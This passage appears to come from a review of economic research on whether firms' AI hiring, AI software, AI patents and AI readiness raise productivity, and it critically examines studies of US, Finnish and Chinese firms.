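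### Organization capital

Babina and colleagues attribute the later gains to organization capital, a firm's own lasting knowledge, which its staff build up by doing the work. For example, one data scientist at a supermarket chain might answer head office's questions about last month's sales, while another builds a system that forecasts demand in each shop and keeps correcting it as the buyers find mistakes. If both quit, the first leaves behind some old reports, but the buyers still use the second's system and the ordering routines they have built around it.

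Firms rarely record such knowledge as an asset in their accounts, so Babina and colleagues used workers' job descriptions to identify the jobs that build it. Long reports that 58% of AI jobs build such knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs. The proportion rose from about half of AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, but stayed near one-third for other jobs. If the rise came from a general fashion for describing one's work as "building systems", the proportion would probably have risen for other jobs too.

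Babina and colleagues found that the gains come from the AI jobs that build organization capital. If hiring any scarce and expensive specialist were simply a sign of a successful firm, both kinds of AI job should go with higher productivity. The finding therefore makes some forms of reverse causation less plausible, since a firm with spare cash could hire either kind. But a well-managed firm may be better at turning projects into lasting systems, and would probably have become more productive even without AI.

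The change in the mix of AI jobs is too small to explain why the gains appeared. Suppose that only jobs that build organization capital raise productivity, and that the effect of each one stayed the same. A rise in their share from a half to two-thirds would then increase the average AI worker's effect on productivity by one-third. This would raise the estimated gain in revenue per employee from 0.2% a year to less than 0.3%, but the later estimate is 1.0%. Either each of these jobs became much more productive, or their effects took years to appear.

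Newer AI may be better suited to this kind of work. Beraja and Talamàs (2026) describe products such as Glean, which collect and index the information scattered around a company so that staff can find it. They argue that such systems let firms build organization capital faster. For example, when an engineer records how she fixed a machine, a colleague at another factory who has never heard of her can find the note.

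Babina also reports especially large gains at firms that began with little organization capital. A firm that relies on paper records and memory presumably gains more from its first good forecasting system than a firm that already has one gains from replacing it. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that firms need well-organised data and routines before AI can help them.

### Why the later result differs

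A significant estimate in one period and an insignificant one in another can differ by chance. The two estimates for revenue per employee are about 0.9 points a year apart. Suppose the later one, over six years, has a standard error of 2.5 points. Treating the two periods as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((2.2 / 8)² + (2.5 / 6)²) ≈ 0.5 points a year

The difference would then be about 1.7 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two TFP estimates are further apart but also less precise.

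The size of a standard deviation may also have changed. If AI shares varied twice as much between firms in the later period, a one-standard-deviation increase would represent twice as many additional AI workers. The measured effect would then double even if each worker contributed the same as before.

The 2024 and 2026 studies measured AI hiring differently, but this can't fully explain their different results, because the newer measure also showed no gains for the previous decade. The newer measure could still be more accurate for recent years than for the early 2010s, when AI workers were so rare that a few incomplete resumes could change a firm's ranking. If such errors had halved the estimate, a true gain of 6% over eight years would have appeared as 3%, and the 2024 results don't rule out a 3% gain.

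Better technology may explain the difference, since AI improved enormously between the two periods and the same engineer could achieve more. Generative AI is unlikely to account for most of it, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, two years before the later period ended. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a 2026 newsletter post, reports Rock's view that the AI now affecting US productivity statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that the recent rise in national productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. It finds that AI has had a small effect on the national figures so far and that most firms use it little or not at all, which is compatible with large gains at the few firms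 that hire many specialists.

Firms may need years to reorganise around AI. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that firms investing in AI shifted towards employing people with more education and technical training. The share of junior workers also rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. Such changes are disruptive and could delay any gains, as in the productivity J-curve.

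Babina and colleagues (2024) tested whether the productivity gains from AI hiring come with a delay. They related AI hiring in 2010–2014 to productivity growth through 2018 and found no significant gain, although firms had had at least four years to learn to use AI. If the gains were missing because firms were still learning, then learning must have taken longer than that, or firms must have needed better tools before they had much to learn.

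Finnish data point to both delay and better technology. Bäck, Hajikhani and colleagues (2022), in *Return of the Solow-paradox in AI?*, matched AI job adverts from 2013 onwards to the productivity of 721 firms in 2016–2019, using fixed effects. They distinguished two reasons why gains might be late:

- If the technology is immature, firms that adopt it early gain nothing, and firms that wait can benefit sooner.
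- If each firm has to reorganise first, every adopter waits several years, whenever it starts.

The study found signs that the returns to hiring AI specialists were negative at first and turned positive by the end of the period, and that gains appeared only three or more years after a firm began hiring them.

It is difficult to separate the effect of experience with AI from differences between early and late adopters, because the calendar year always equals the year of adoption plus the years since adoption. A firm that started hiring in 2013 has six years of experience by 2019, while one that started in 2016 has three. If the first firm is gaining more in 2019, the reason could be its longer experience or something about firms that start early. Comparing both firms three years after they started removes the difference in experience, but the second firm will have had better technology because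 it started later. Four years of productivity data is also a short period for such a comparison. The adverts came from a single job site, so a firm that advertised only elsewhere would appear to have no AI.

The Finnish gains appeared only in firms with more than 499 employees. In the US, Babina and colleagues found that the link between AI hiring and growth was much stronger among firms that were already large. They suggest this is because large firms have more data. Fixed costs may also matter, since an AI team that costs €1 million a year comes to €200 per employee at a firm with 5,000 people and €10,000 at a firm with 100.

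The firms that hired most heavily after 2018 may not be the ones that had done so earlier. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. In the US, an average of 73% of the most central tenth of firms in these flows were still in that tenth a year later, compared with 91% for flows of other workers. So the later adopters could simply be better firms. Axios reports that Tedeschi found faster productivity growth in sectors with high AI adoption, but that these sectors were already growing faster before the pandemic.

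The 2026 study's checks for industry shocks and existing trends count against this explanation, at least where firms were already improving faster before 2018. A more direct test would follow only firms present in both periods and compare those that built AI teams before 2014 with similar firms that started in 2018. Better technology would be the more likely reason if both groups gained equally after 2018, and accumulated learning would be more likely if the early starters gained more.

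On current evidence, better machine learning and slow reorganisation together explain the change more convincingly than either does alone. The early US hiring had time to take effect but produced no visible gain, which delay alone does not easily explain. However, the later gains build up gradually and depend on jobs that create lasting systems, which suggests that better tools are not enough.

### Knowledge that moves with AI staff

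AI workers take some of what they learn with them when they change jobs. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Gavin Wang, Chun Feng and Tianshu Sun used over 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers as they moved among more than 16,000 US firms. They examined whether a firm becomes more productive when its new AI staff come from companies that have invested heavily in AI. They call this benefit a spillover because the new employer gains from another firm's investment.

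Suppose a bank hires ten AI engineers, six from a retailer where 5% of staff work on AI and four from an insurer where 1% do. The average AI share at their former employers is 3.4%. If all ten had come from the insurer, the average would be 1%. The bank hires ten engineers either way, so any extra productivity associated with the higher average reflects where they came from rather than how many there are.

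Wang and colleagues estimated a Cobb-Douglas production function and found that firms benefit from the AI investment of the companies they hire from. Adjusted for the number of workers involved, these spillovers were two to three times as large as those from other IT staff.

The benefit depended on how the former employer worked. Hiring brought significant productivity gains when the specialists came from companies with few layers of management, or from companies that used the lean startup method of testing rough versions of a product on customers and revising them quickly. Hiring from companies without these traits brought little gain. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary IT skills transfer easily because many firms install the same systems in the same way, whereas AI has to fit each firm's data and customers. An engineer who has seen many small trials fail knows more about fitting AI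 to a firm than one who has only built models to a specification.

A firm that can attract engineers from an admired technology company is probably doing well already, which would produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables, including one based on how strictly each state enforces non-compete agreements, which stop staff from joining a competitor. Strict enforcement should reduce the movement of AI workers for reasons unrelated to any one firm's success. But it also helps a firm keep experienced staff, which could affect productivity directly.

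These spillovers suggest that some of the valuable knowledge is not specific to one firm, since engineers would otherwise bring nothing useful to a new employer. They are still compatible with the finding that AI's benefits come from firm-specific knowledge if engineers take the skill of building AI systems with them and leave the systems behind. An engineer who moves from the retailer to the bank has no use for the retailer's demand forecasts, but can still apply what they learned about testing forecasts and persuading staff to rely on them.

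Spillovers also affect the estimates for AI hiring. If a firm with few AI workers hires some from heavy investors and learns from them, the comparison group gains some of the benefit of the investors' spending, and the measured gap between the two kinds of firm is smaller than AI's full effect. Sales taken from rivals have the opposite effect, making the gap too large. No study has yet measured both in the same firms.

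Investors also appear to value a firm's position in the flow of AI workers between firms. Li and colleagues gave each firm a centrality score, which is higher for firms that attract many AI workers, especially from other high-scoring firms. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year (standard error 0.7 points), after controlling for firm and year fixed effects and the numbers of AI workers and other staff. Enterprise value is roughly the market value of a firm's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. It reflects expected profits, so it can rise without any change in productivity, as market values did at firms that hired more AI workers in the 2010s.

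## Evidence from AI software, equipment and patents

Measures of AI hiring can miss firms that buy AI from a supplier, but records of installed software can identify them. Acharya and colleagues used such records to study US firms and found that productivity was about 9% higher after a firm installed its first AI product, relative to firms that had not installed one. Other studies identify AI from patents or from the wording of annual reports.

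### Productivity after a firm's first AI product

Acharya and colleagues studied 2,600 listed firms from 2011 to 2021, all with at least one patent. All 518 adopters installed their first AI product in 2016 or later. The researchers used stacked comparisons of each year's adopters with firms that had no AI product yet, covering up to five years before and after adoption. They calculated TFP from value added and measured it relative to other firms in the same industry and year, so that an industry-wide boom wouldn't look like an effect of AI.

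| Outcome | After 1, 2 and 3 years | Statistically significant? | Observations (1 year; 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added TFP | 8.5%, 8.3%, 9.7% | Yes | 59,981; 40,841 |
| Employees | 1.9%, 2.4%, 2.9% | No | 59,981; 40,841 |
| Capital stock | −0.9%, 0.1%, 0.7% | No | 59,981; 40,841 |
| R&D, share of assets | 0.6 points each year | Yes | 65,054; 44,353 |
| Capital spending, share of assets | 0.0, −0.1, −0.1 points | No | 65,018; 44,332 |
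| Production costs, share of sales | 14.5, 15.4, 12.1 points | No | 65,054; 44,353 |
| Overheads, share of sales | −0.1, −1.3, −1.7 points | No | 56,546; 39,179 |
| All operating costs, share of sales | 13.2, 6.3, 0.0 points | No | 65,054; 44,353 |
| Patents filed | 14.0%, 16.1%, 19.1% | Yes | 60,738; 38,245 |

All rows use data from 2011 to 2021, but the number of observations differs by outcome. There are more observations than yearly firm records because a firm without AI serves as a comparison for several groups of adopters.

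The three TFP estimates average 8.9%. The first has a two-standard-error range of about 5% to 12%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the three estimates don't show how the gain changes with each year after adoption. The AI variable stays at 1 in every year after adoption, so the "one-year" estimate also includes the 2021 productivity of a firm that adopted in 2016. And because the data end in 2021, the three-year estimate can come only from firms that had adopted by 2018.

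The 8.9% would also be smaller if TFP were based on revenue. If a firm with $20 million of revenue and $10 million of purchases sells another $890,000 with the same staff, equipment and purchases, its value added rises by 8.9% but its revenue by only 4.5%.

The cost estimates are too imprecise to show that AI left costs unchanged. For total operating costs, the one-year range runs from a fall of 30 cents per dollar of sales to a rise of 56 cents. One likely reason is that the sample includes about 470 drug companies, some of which probably have high costs and almost no sales. The estimates for overheads are more precise, but they are still consistent with a fall of about four cents per dollar after three years, which would be a large saving. The estimates for capital spending are much more precise, so the conclusion that adopters did not buy much more equipment is safer than the conclusion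 that they did not cut costs.

Acharya and colleagues calculated value added as operating profit before depreciation plus the wage bill. Where a firm didn't publish its wages, they multiplied its headcount by the industry's average wage. Headcount barely changed, so most of the extra value added must have been profit. At a firm with $60 million of wages and $40 million of profit, an 8.9% rise in value added would mean about 22% more profit if wages stayed the same. The firm could have earned this by working more efficiently or by charging higher prices.

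### Other explanations for the gain

A typical adopter had about ten times the assets of a typical firm that never adopted. Its TFP was about 16% lower on average over the period, which counts against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which the most productive firms buy AI. But large firms with low productivity may have been catching up for other reasons. Acharya and colleagues found no sign that adopters' TFP was already rising relative to other firms' in the three years before adoption, though this check would not detect the effect of a new management plan that began at the same time as the software.

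The most obvious alternative explanation is that firms adopted other software at around the same time. Several of the AI products in the data, such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine, are parts of larger cloud platforms. A firm that first uses one of them may have recently moved its databases, accounts and online shop to the cloud. The main regression does not control for this, whereas Babina and colleagues did control for other information technology in their study of AI hiring. The pandemic adds to the problem because it fell in the last two years of the data, when retailers with good online shops probably did better than other retailers, whether or not they used AI.

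To make the two groups more alike, Acharya and colleagues gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters in size, cash and stock market valuation. They report the reweighted results for patents but not for TFP. The estimated increase in patents shrank from 19% to 14% and was no longer clearly significant, and the increase in citations per patent shrank from 39% to 17%. If the TFP estimate shrank by as much, the gain would be closer to 4% to 6% than to 9%.

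Acharya and colleagues also used the university instrument. The resulting estimates imply that adopting AI doubles a firm's TFP and multiplies its patents by about 450. They count these estimates as support for their main results, but no software has effects that large. The regressions also leave out firm fixed effects, because a firm's value of the instrument never changes, so they compare firms that already differed before any of them had AI. Most likely, firms with many graduates from strong universities patent more and are more productive for reasons unrelated to AI.

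A placebo test raises a different doubt. Acharya and colleagues reran the patent regressions after assigning fictitious adoption dates to randomly chosen firms without AI. These dates should have no effect, yet the firms appeared to file 19% fewer patents, and the estimated effects were significantly negative for four of the eight patent outcomes. Because the outcomes are related, one unlucky draw could make several of them significant. The standard errors could also be too small, in which case the real results are less certain than they look. Repeating the draw several hundred times would show which explanation is right.

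### Inventions as the source of the gain

Acharya and colleagues argue that AI raises productivity by making research more efficient. After adopting AI, firms increased their R&D spending by an amount equal to 0.6% of their assets. Adopters' R&D spending averaged 4.7% of assets over the whole period. They also filed about 18% more patents per inventor and per dollar of R&D after adoption. The number of inventors rose while total employment hardly changed, so firms seem to have shifted staff towards research.

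For example, Microsoft researchers looking for a new battery material used AI models to narrow 32.6 million candidates to about 500,000, then used physics simulations and further AI screening to reach 18 worth considering for the laboratory. They made and tested the best one, and the project took less than nine months. Microsoft then applied for a patent on the resulting electrolytes.

More inventions don't necessarily mean higher productivity. Babina and colleagues found that AI hiring from 2010 to 2018 was associated with 24% more product patents but no gain in TFP. Their study included firms without patents and mostly covered earlier years, which may explain why their results differ from those of Acharya and colleagues. Acharya and colleagues studied only firms that patent, where AI has the best chance of helping through research, so their 8.9% estimate may not apply to firms that don't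 invent, such as a hotel chain or haulage company.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The rise in patents became clear only two years after adoption, and a firm usually files a patent before it sells the product. Gains from new products should therefore appear late and keep growing, but the TFP estimates are almost as large at one year as at three. Averaging over several years may hide some of the growth, but better stock control or pricing would explain an early gain at least as well as new products would.

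The gains in patenting were no larger at high-tech firms, and mostly no larger at big ones. On several measures, such as how original the patents were, the gains were larger at firms with a single line of business. Acharya and colleagues had expected the opposite, because diversified firms have more data for AI to work with. They suggest that this is because single-business firms have more consistent data and fewer departments to coordinate.

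### Non-adopters and the 0.61% estimate

Part of the 8.9% gap could come from other firms falling behind. Acharya and colleagues estimated that TFP fell by about 0.7% at firms without AI after others adopted it, and they suggest that competition from adopters may be responsible. If the estimate is right, adopters' own TFP rose by about 8.1%.

The 0.7% may not be a real loss. The study measures each firm's TFP against its industry's average, so when some firms become more productive, the measured TFP of the others falls even if their productivity hasn't changed. If a tenth of an industry's firms adopt AI and gain 8.5%, the measured TFP of the rest drops by about 0.9%.

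The regression's year constants should remove most of this distortion, but they would also remove most of any real loss that hit all the non-adopters in the same year. What remains is hard to interpret because a firm without AI appears in several of the stacked comparisons. Its 2018 productivity counts as "after adoption" in the comparison for 2016 adopters and "before adoption" in the one for 2020 adopters. The figure is the same in both, so the difference between "before" and "after" is weak evidence of whether competitors' AI harmed the firm. In slides on the study, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not examine spillovers.

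To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they weighted each group's change in TFP by its share of US GDP in 2015:

economy-wide change = adopters' share of GDP × their change + non-adopters' share of GDP × their change

| Group | Share of GDP | Change in TFP | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8.72% | 7.8% | 0.68% |
| Other firms in the sample | 9.89% | −0.7% | −0.07% |
| Rest of the economy | 81.39% | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
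| Total | 100% | | 0.61% |

(The table uses changes in logarithms, which is why adopters' gain is 7.8% here and not 8.1%.)

The total depends heavily on the third row. The sample covers less than a fifth of GDP, and the calculation assumes that AI had no effect on the rest. If firms outside the sample had lost 0.7% as well, the total would be about 0.04%. That is an extreme case, because government and housing don't compete with listed companies. But many private firms do, and some probably lost customers to adopters. Others may have used AI themselves and gained.

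The weights also favour the largest companies, while the 8.9% estimate comes from a regression that counts each adopter equally. If AI raised productivity by 12% at smaller adopters and by 4% at the largest ones, which produce most of the group's value added, the contribution to GDP would be much closer to that of a 4% gain at every adopter.

The 0.61% is better understood as a one-off rise in the level of productivity than as a contribution to growth in a typical year after adoption, which is how Acharya and colleagues describe it. Adopters' TFP was about 8% to 10% higher at each of the three horizons, and did not rise by another 8% every year. Spread over the six years from 2016 to 2021, 0.61% is about 0.1% a year. That is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast for AI of 0.064 percentage points a year, or about 0.64% over ten years, which Acharya and colleagues cite as a low estimate.

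### Firms with AI patents

*Quantifying the impact of AI on productivity and labor demand*, by Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues, used confidential US Census records to compare firms with and without AI patents. According to Acharya and colleagues, the study found about 8% higher TFP at manufacturers with at least one AI patent.

This is close to the 8.9% for installed software, but the two results don't confirm each other, because the patent figure compares AI inventors with other manufacturers, while the software figure measures how much productivity changed after firms installed AI. A manufacturer that patents AI usually has a research department, skilled engineers and money for lawyers, and was probably more productive than others before its first AI patent.

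A patent identifies the firm that invented a technology, which may not be the firm that uses it. A camera maker that patents a way to recognise faces may sell it in every camera without using any AI in its factories. If its sales rise, the gain comes from selling a good product and provides little evidence of what the software would do for a food company. Patent counts also miss firms that use AI without inventing any, which may be common outside the software industry. In the installation data, 45% of transport companies and 37% of retailers had adopted AI, compared with 29% of software companies.

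Many firms do more than install AI but don't invent it themselves. Castellacci uses the term "co-invention" for finding a new use for technology that others developed. This can take a lot of work and knowledge of the business without producing an AI patent. When Acharya and colleagues excluded AI patents from their counts, adopters' patenting still rose by about as much as when they were included. Firms therefore used AI to invent other things, as Microsoft's researchers did when they used it to find an electrolyte. A battery company that did the same with bought software would not be counted in a study based on AI patents.

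Counting firms that use AI but have no AI patents as non-users makes the estimated effect of AI too small. Suppose AI raises productivity by 6% at every firm that uses it, and a fifth of the firms without AI patents use it. The comparison group then gains 1.2% on average, and the measured effect is 4.8%. The research strength of firms with AI patents biases the estimate upward, and this could easily outweigh the downward bias.

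### A 14.2% gain from 1% more "AI penetration"

*AI-Driven Productivity Gains* (2023) reports a far larger effect at 2,899 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2021. According to its abstract, each 1% increase in AI penetration leads to a 14.2% increase in TFP. The regression includes firm and year fixed effects and controls such as total assets and profitability.

The study measures "AI penetration" by dividing the number of AI keywords in a firm's annual report by the length of the management discussion. It uses no data on robots, software or spending. Some keywords are specific, such as "deep learning" and "speech recognition". Others are "intelligent", "integration", "automatic control" and "CNC" (computer numerical control, which factories have used to run machine tools for decades). A manufacturer that writes about its new CNC lathes therefore raises its measured AI penetration.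 The researchers considered using robot statistics, but these mostly cover whole industries, so they can't show which firms adopted AI.

The 14.2% can't be the TFP gain from a 1% increase in keywords, as the abstract implies. Doubling a firm's keyword mentions takes about 70 successive 1% increases, which at 14.2% each would multiply its productivity by about 10,000.

A more sensible reading applies the coefficient of 0.142 to one unit of the index. If the index is in percent, one unit is one percentage point of the text. A firm that went from 10 keyword mentions to 20 in a discussion of 10,000 words would then have about 1.4% higher TFP. If the index is a fraction, one unit is the whole text, and the same ten extra mentions would go with about 0.01% higher TFP. Either scale is possible, but neither gives a result close to the headline figure.

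The study's other results suggest that even this gain may not be a gain in productivity. A one-unit increase in the index was associated with about 20% more revenue and 23% more employees, so revenue per employee did not rise. If revenue rose by 20% and TFP by 14%, the combined contribution of all the inputs can have grown by only about 6%. With an exponent of 0.25 for labour, the extra employees would account for all of that growth, leaving nothing for the extra materials a manufacturer needs to sell 20% more. The most likely explanation is that the estimated exponents are too low, which makes any growing firm look more productive. Growing firms may also have more new equipment to write about.

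To deal with reverse causation, the study used the revenue of the software industry in each firm's region as an instrument, on the reasoning that manufacturers near software companies adopt AI more readily. But such regions also tend to have better engineers, more finance and richer customers, all of which could help a manufacturer directly. With the instrument, the estimated effect on employment is 18 times the estimate without it, and implies that a one-unit increase in the index multiplies a firm's workforce by about 60. Because this effect is implausibly large, the results from the instrument are not good evidence that AI raised TFP.

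The estimated effect was 18.6% at private firms, with no clear effect at state-owned ones. The study attributes the difference to poor incentives in state firms. Another possibility is that state firms mention "intelligent manufacturing" because it is government policy, whether or not they have changed their factories. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Robots and other equipment

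There is better evidence that industrial robots raise productivity. *AI-Driven Productivity Gains* cites a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which covered industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised labour productivity and TFP without reducing total employment. Most robots of that period repeated programmed movements and did not learn from data. The result is therefore a reason to expect gains from automating factory work, but it provides little evidence about the effects of software that forecasts demand or reads invoices.

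The value of a firm's equipment would also be a poor guide to whether the firm had adopted AI. In the US installation data, neither capital spending nor the capital stock rose noticeably after adoption. This is unsurprising, since free software and cloud subscriptions rarely appear among a firm's assets. A measure based on equipment would therefore have shown little change at the firms whose productivity rose. It would work better for manufacturers that buy their own servers and automated machinery, though much of the equipment counted would not be AI.

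## Hiring and assets compared in the same Chinese firms

Studies of AI hiring and studies of AI software cover different firms and years, so their results may differ because of the firms rather than how each study measures AI. A fairer comparison would measure AI hiring and AI assets in the same firms. Zeng and colleagues have such data for over 3,000 listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2022, but they estimated the effect on productivity only for an index that combines AI hiring, AI assets and mentions of AI in annual reports. They compared hiring and assets separately only to see which grows when AI becomes more useful in a firm's technical field.

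### Domain AI readiness

Zeng and colleagues argue that AI helps a firm only once people have worked out how to combine it with that firm's kind of technology. They suggest that drug companies that tried AI early got little from it because the biological data were still scattered or inaccessible. They use patents to measure "domain AI readiness", the degree to which AI has spread in a technical field.

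Every patent carries codes for the technical fields it draws on, such as medical preparations or machine-tool parts. Using more than 50 million Chinese patent applications, Zeng and colleagues calculated readiness in four steps:

1. They took a list of AI-related codes from official Chinese documents.
2. For each year, they counted how often every other code appeared on the same patent as an AI code.
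3. They ranked the codes by this count and divided them into ten groups, scored from 1 for the top group down to 0.1 for the bottom one. A code that never appeared with an AI code scored 0.
4. They averaged the scores of the fields in which a firm had applied for patents that year, weighted by the number of patents in each.

Their example is a fictional company with ten patents in 2016. One is in length measurement (score 0.8), six are in medical diagnosis and surgery (0.5) and three are in healthcare computing (0.6):

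readiness = (1 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.56

The average in the real data is 0.48. Only a firm with all its patents in top-scoring fields reaches 1.

A firm's readiness can rise because AI spreads in its existing fields or because the firm moves into other fields. Machine-tool parts, for example, went from the second-lowest group in 2016 to the top group in 2022. A firm that patented only in that field would have seen its readiness rise from 0.2 to 1 without changing what it did. To isolate this external part, Zeng and colleagues fixed each firm's mix of fields at its total for 2016–2022 and let only the scores change. For the internal part, they fixed the scores and let only the mix change.

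They treat external readiness as independent of the firm's own decisions, which is only partly true because the fixed mix includes patents from the end of the period. If a firm moved into machine tools in 2020 because AI was spreading there, its external readiness rises from 2016 onwards, years before it entered the field. A mix based on patents from before 2016 would avoid this.

The scores are also ranks, so they don't capture progress that reaches every field equally. Ranking by the number of AI patents favours large fields, but Zeng and colleagues found similar results when they used AI's share of each field's patents instead.

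They believe academic research is the main reason that readiness rises. From 2016 to 2022, AI patents in healthcare computing and bioinformatics grew by about 54% a year, compared with 31% in other fields of the same broad class. Companies filed more AI patents in a field when research institutions had filed more there in the previous two years. Patents by private individuals had no such effect, which makes it less likely that everyone was simply entering the same fields at once.

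### Hiring rises with readiness, but assets may not

Zeng and colleagues first compared firms with each other, controlling for size, debt, stock market valuation and year. They then added firm fixed effects, which compare each firm with itself in other years. The three AI measures have different units, so the table divides each estimate by the standard deviation of its measure.

| AI measure | Difference between firms | Change within a firm | Standard error of the change |
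|---|---|---|---|
| AI hiring | 0.64 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| AI assets | 0.26 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| AI mentions | 0.39 | −0.026 | 0.036 |

Each figure is the change, in standard deviations, associated with a rise in readiness from 0 to 1. In the original units, the within-firm estimates are 0.0455 for hiring, which is statistically significant, and 0.0654 for assets, which is not.

Firms in AI-ready fields had more of everything measured, including about two and a half times the AI assets of otherwise similar firms with a readiness of 0. But most of these differences already existed or came from lasting features of the firms. When AI spread further in a firm's own fields, only AI hiring clearly increased.

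One plausible reading is that firms respond to new uses for AI by looking for people who can build them, while their spending on computers and software depends more on firm size. That would fit the very broad list of AI assets, which includes ordinary office equipment.

The evidence for a difference between hiring and assets is weak, though. The two within-firm estimates differ by 0.039 standard deviations. If the two are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.035, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The estimate for assets is also imprecise, consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 24% rise in their value, and a 24% rise would be a substantial response.

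Hiring may also stand out because it is a flow, while assets are a stock. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 million yuan of AI-classed equipment and normally spends 20 million a year replacing what wears out. When AI becomes useful in its field, the firm spends 30 million and doubles the share of its job adverts that ask for AI skills. Its hiring measure doubles at once, but its stock of equipment grows by only 10% in the first year. The two responses may be equally serious, but the change in hiring is much easier to detect in a seven-year panel.

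Some of the drop in the estimates could also come from a change in measure. Zeng and colleagues used total readiness to compare firms with each other, but only its external part to compare each firm with itself.

They report that the combined index rises with readiness within firms too, with a coefficient of 0.9775. That is too large to fit the results for its three components, whose within-firm changes in the table average only about 0.02 and add up to only 0.05. The reported standard error of 0.0172 is about what an average of the three would produce, so the coefficient is probably a misprint. If the true figure is near 0.02, the index as a whole did not clearly rise with readiness.

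### No separate productivity estimates for hiring and assets

A firm's choice to hire specialists when its field becomes ready for AI doesn't show that specialists raise productivity more than equipment does. Showing that would require a regression of next year's productivity on hiring, assets and mentions as separate variables, which Zeng and colleagues don't report.

The combined index can hide opposite effects. Suppose one standard deviation more AI hiring raises productivity by 2%, one standard deviation more AI assets lowers it by 4%, and mentions have no effect. If the three vary independently, a firm that increases all of them by one standard deviation becomes 2% less productive, and the regression on the index shows a loss of 2%. An economist who saw only that figure might conclude that AI hiring is harmful.

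It isn't clear how much each component counts in the index. Zeng and colleagues write that they added the three standardised measures. If the measures were unrelated, the sum would have a standard deviation of about 1.7, but they report 0.626, which is closer to that of an average. Equal weights would also make the index rise with company size much faster than it does in their regressions, because AI assets are so closely tied to size.

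Wu and Wang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, come closest to the missing test. They studied about 1,800 Chinese startups founded between 2011 and 2020, and measured AI with job adverts, the firms' posts on the social media platform WeChat, and news reports. They accumulated each measure over time, with older items losing 15% of their weight a year, so all three are stocks rather than a mix of stocks and flows. When they entered the three measures separately, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that all had the same effect, so they combined them.

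But the outcome was the number of new products, counted from software copyrights and trademarks, because startups don't publish reliable revenue figures. None of the three measures covers equipment either. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially when measures rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

Wang (2026), in *Can AI Talent Investment Reduce Corporate Risk?*, used nearly the same hiring measure for listed Chinese firms from 2016 to 2024. On average, 1.5% of a firm's job adverts were for AI jobs, and the median was zero. With firm and year fixed effects, the stock exchange was 0.34 percentage points less likely to have marked a firm as financially troubled when the firm's share of AI adverts was 4.5 percentage points higher. This difference is sizeable because only 2.9% of the yearly observations carried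 such a mark.

Wang concludes that AI hiring reduces risk partly by improving productive efficiency. Wang tests whether hiring reduces risk more at firms with low TFP, and finds some evidence that it does, but the regressions never relate AI hiring to later TFP, so they don't test the conclusion. Reverse causation is also an obvious possibility, because firms in trouble often stop hiring, and Wang sets AI hiring to zero for firms that advertised no jobs.

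Other studies estimate the effect of AI on TFP directly but don't separate the effect of AI hiring from that of AI assets. Jian, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The sustainability payoff of AI*, compared listed Chinese firms from 2011 to 2023 and found that greater AI intensity raised TFP. Xu and Han, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Total Factor Productivity*, studied how the effect of AI adoption varied with firm characteristics among 3,366 firms from 2015 to 2023.

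### The combined index and next year's productivity

The main regression by Zeng and colleagues lets the effect of the AI index depend on readiness. It includes firm and year fixed effects, and productivity is in logarithms. The effect of one more unit of the index is

effect = coefficient on the index + coefficient on the interaction × readiness

The interaction is the index multiplied by readiness. A positive coefficient means AI's effect is more favorable in ready fields, but the total effect can still be negative. For revenue per employee at full readiness, the total effect is −0.0297 + 0.0272 = −0.0025, a loss of about 0.25%.

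| Outcome | Readiness used | Index | Interaction | Effect at average readiness | Effect at full readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | Total | −0.0297 | 0.0272 | −0.0167 | −0.0025 |
| TFP | Total | −0.0299 | 0.0157 | −0.0224 | −0.0142 |
| Revenue per employee | External | −0.0774 | 0.0822 | −0.0380 | +0.0048 |
| TFP | External | −0.0572 | 0.0480 | −0.0342 | −0.0092 |

At average readiness, one more unit of the index goes with about 2% to 4% lower productivity the following year. One unit is a large change, about 1.6 standard deviations. One standard deviation goes with 1% to 2.4% lower productivity.

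Zeng and colleagues write that the overall effect of AI is positive in fields with high readiness. In their main results, that is true only for revenue per employee with external readiness, and only for firms with readiness above 0.94. Even there, the gain of 0.0048 is not statistically significant, because it is at most 1.6 times its standard error. That standard error is at least 0.0274 − 0.0244 = 0.0030, since the standard error of a sum can't be smaller than the difference between the standard errors of its two parts.

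The interaction is better supported. For external readiness, with revenue per employee as the outcome, its coefficient is three times its standard error. For internal readiness, it is not significant for either outcome, so firms that moved into AI-ready fields did not clearly get more from their AI. The results are evidence that AI did less badly where it had spread further, but not that it raised productivity there. Zeng and colleagues advise firms in unready fields to wait before investing, and their estimates support that advice better than they support investing once the field is ready.

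The pattern also appears among firms that never applied for an AI patent, so AI inventors don't explain it. For revenue per employee, the interaction with total readiness was 0.0914 among these firms, more than three times the whole-sample figure. The sum at full readiness was +0.0047 for revenue per employee and −0.0122 for TFP, close to the results with external readiness.

Part of the average loss in TFP may come from how TFP is measured. Equipment classed as AI counts as capital and AI specialists count as labor as soon as a firm has them, so measured TFP falls until output catches up.

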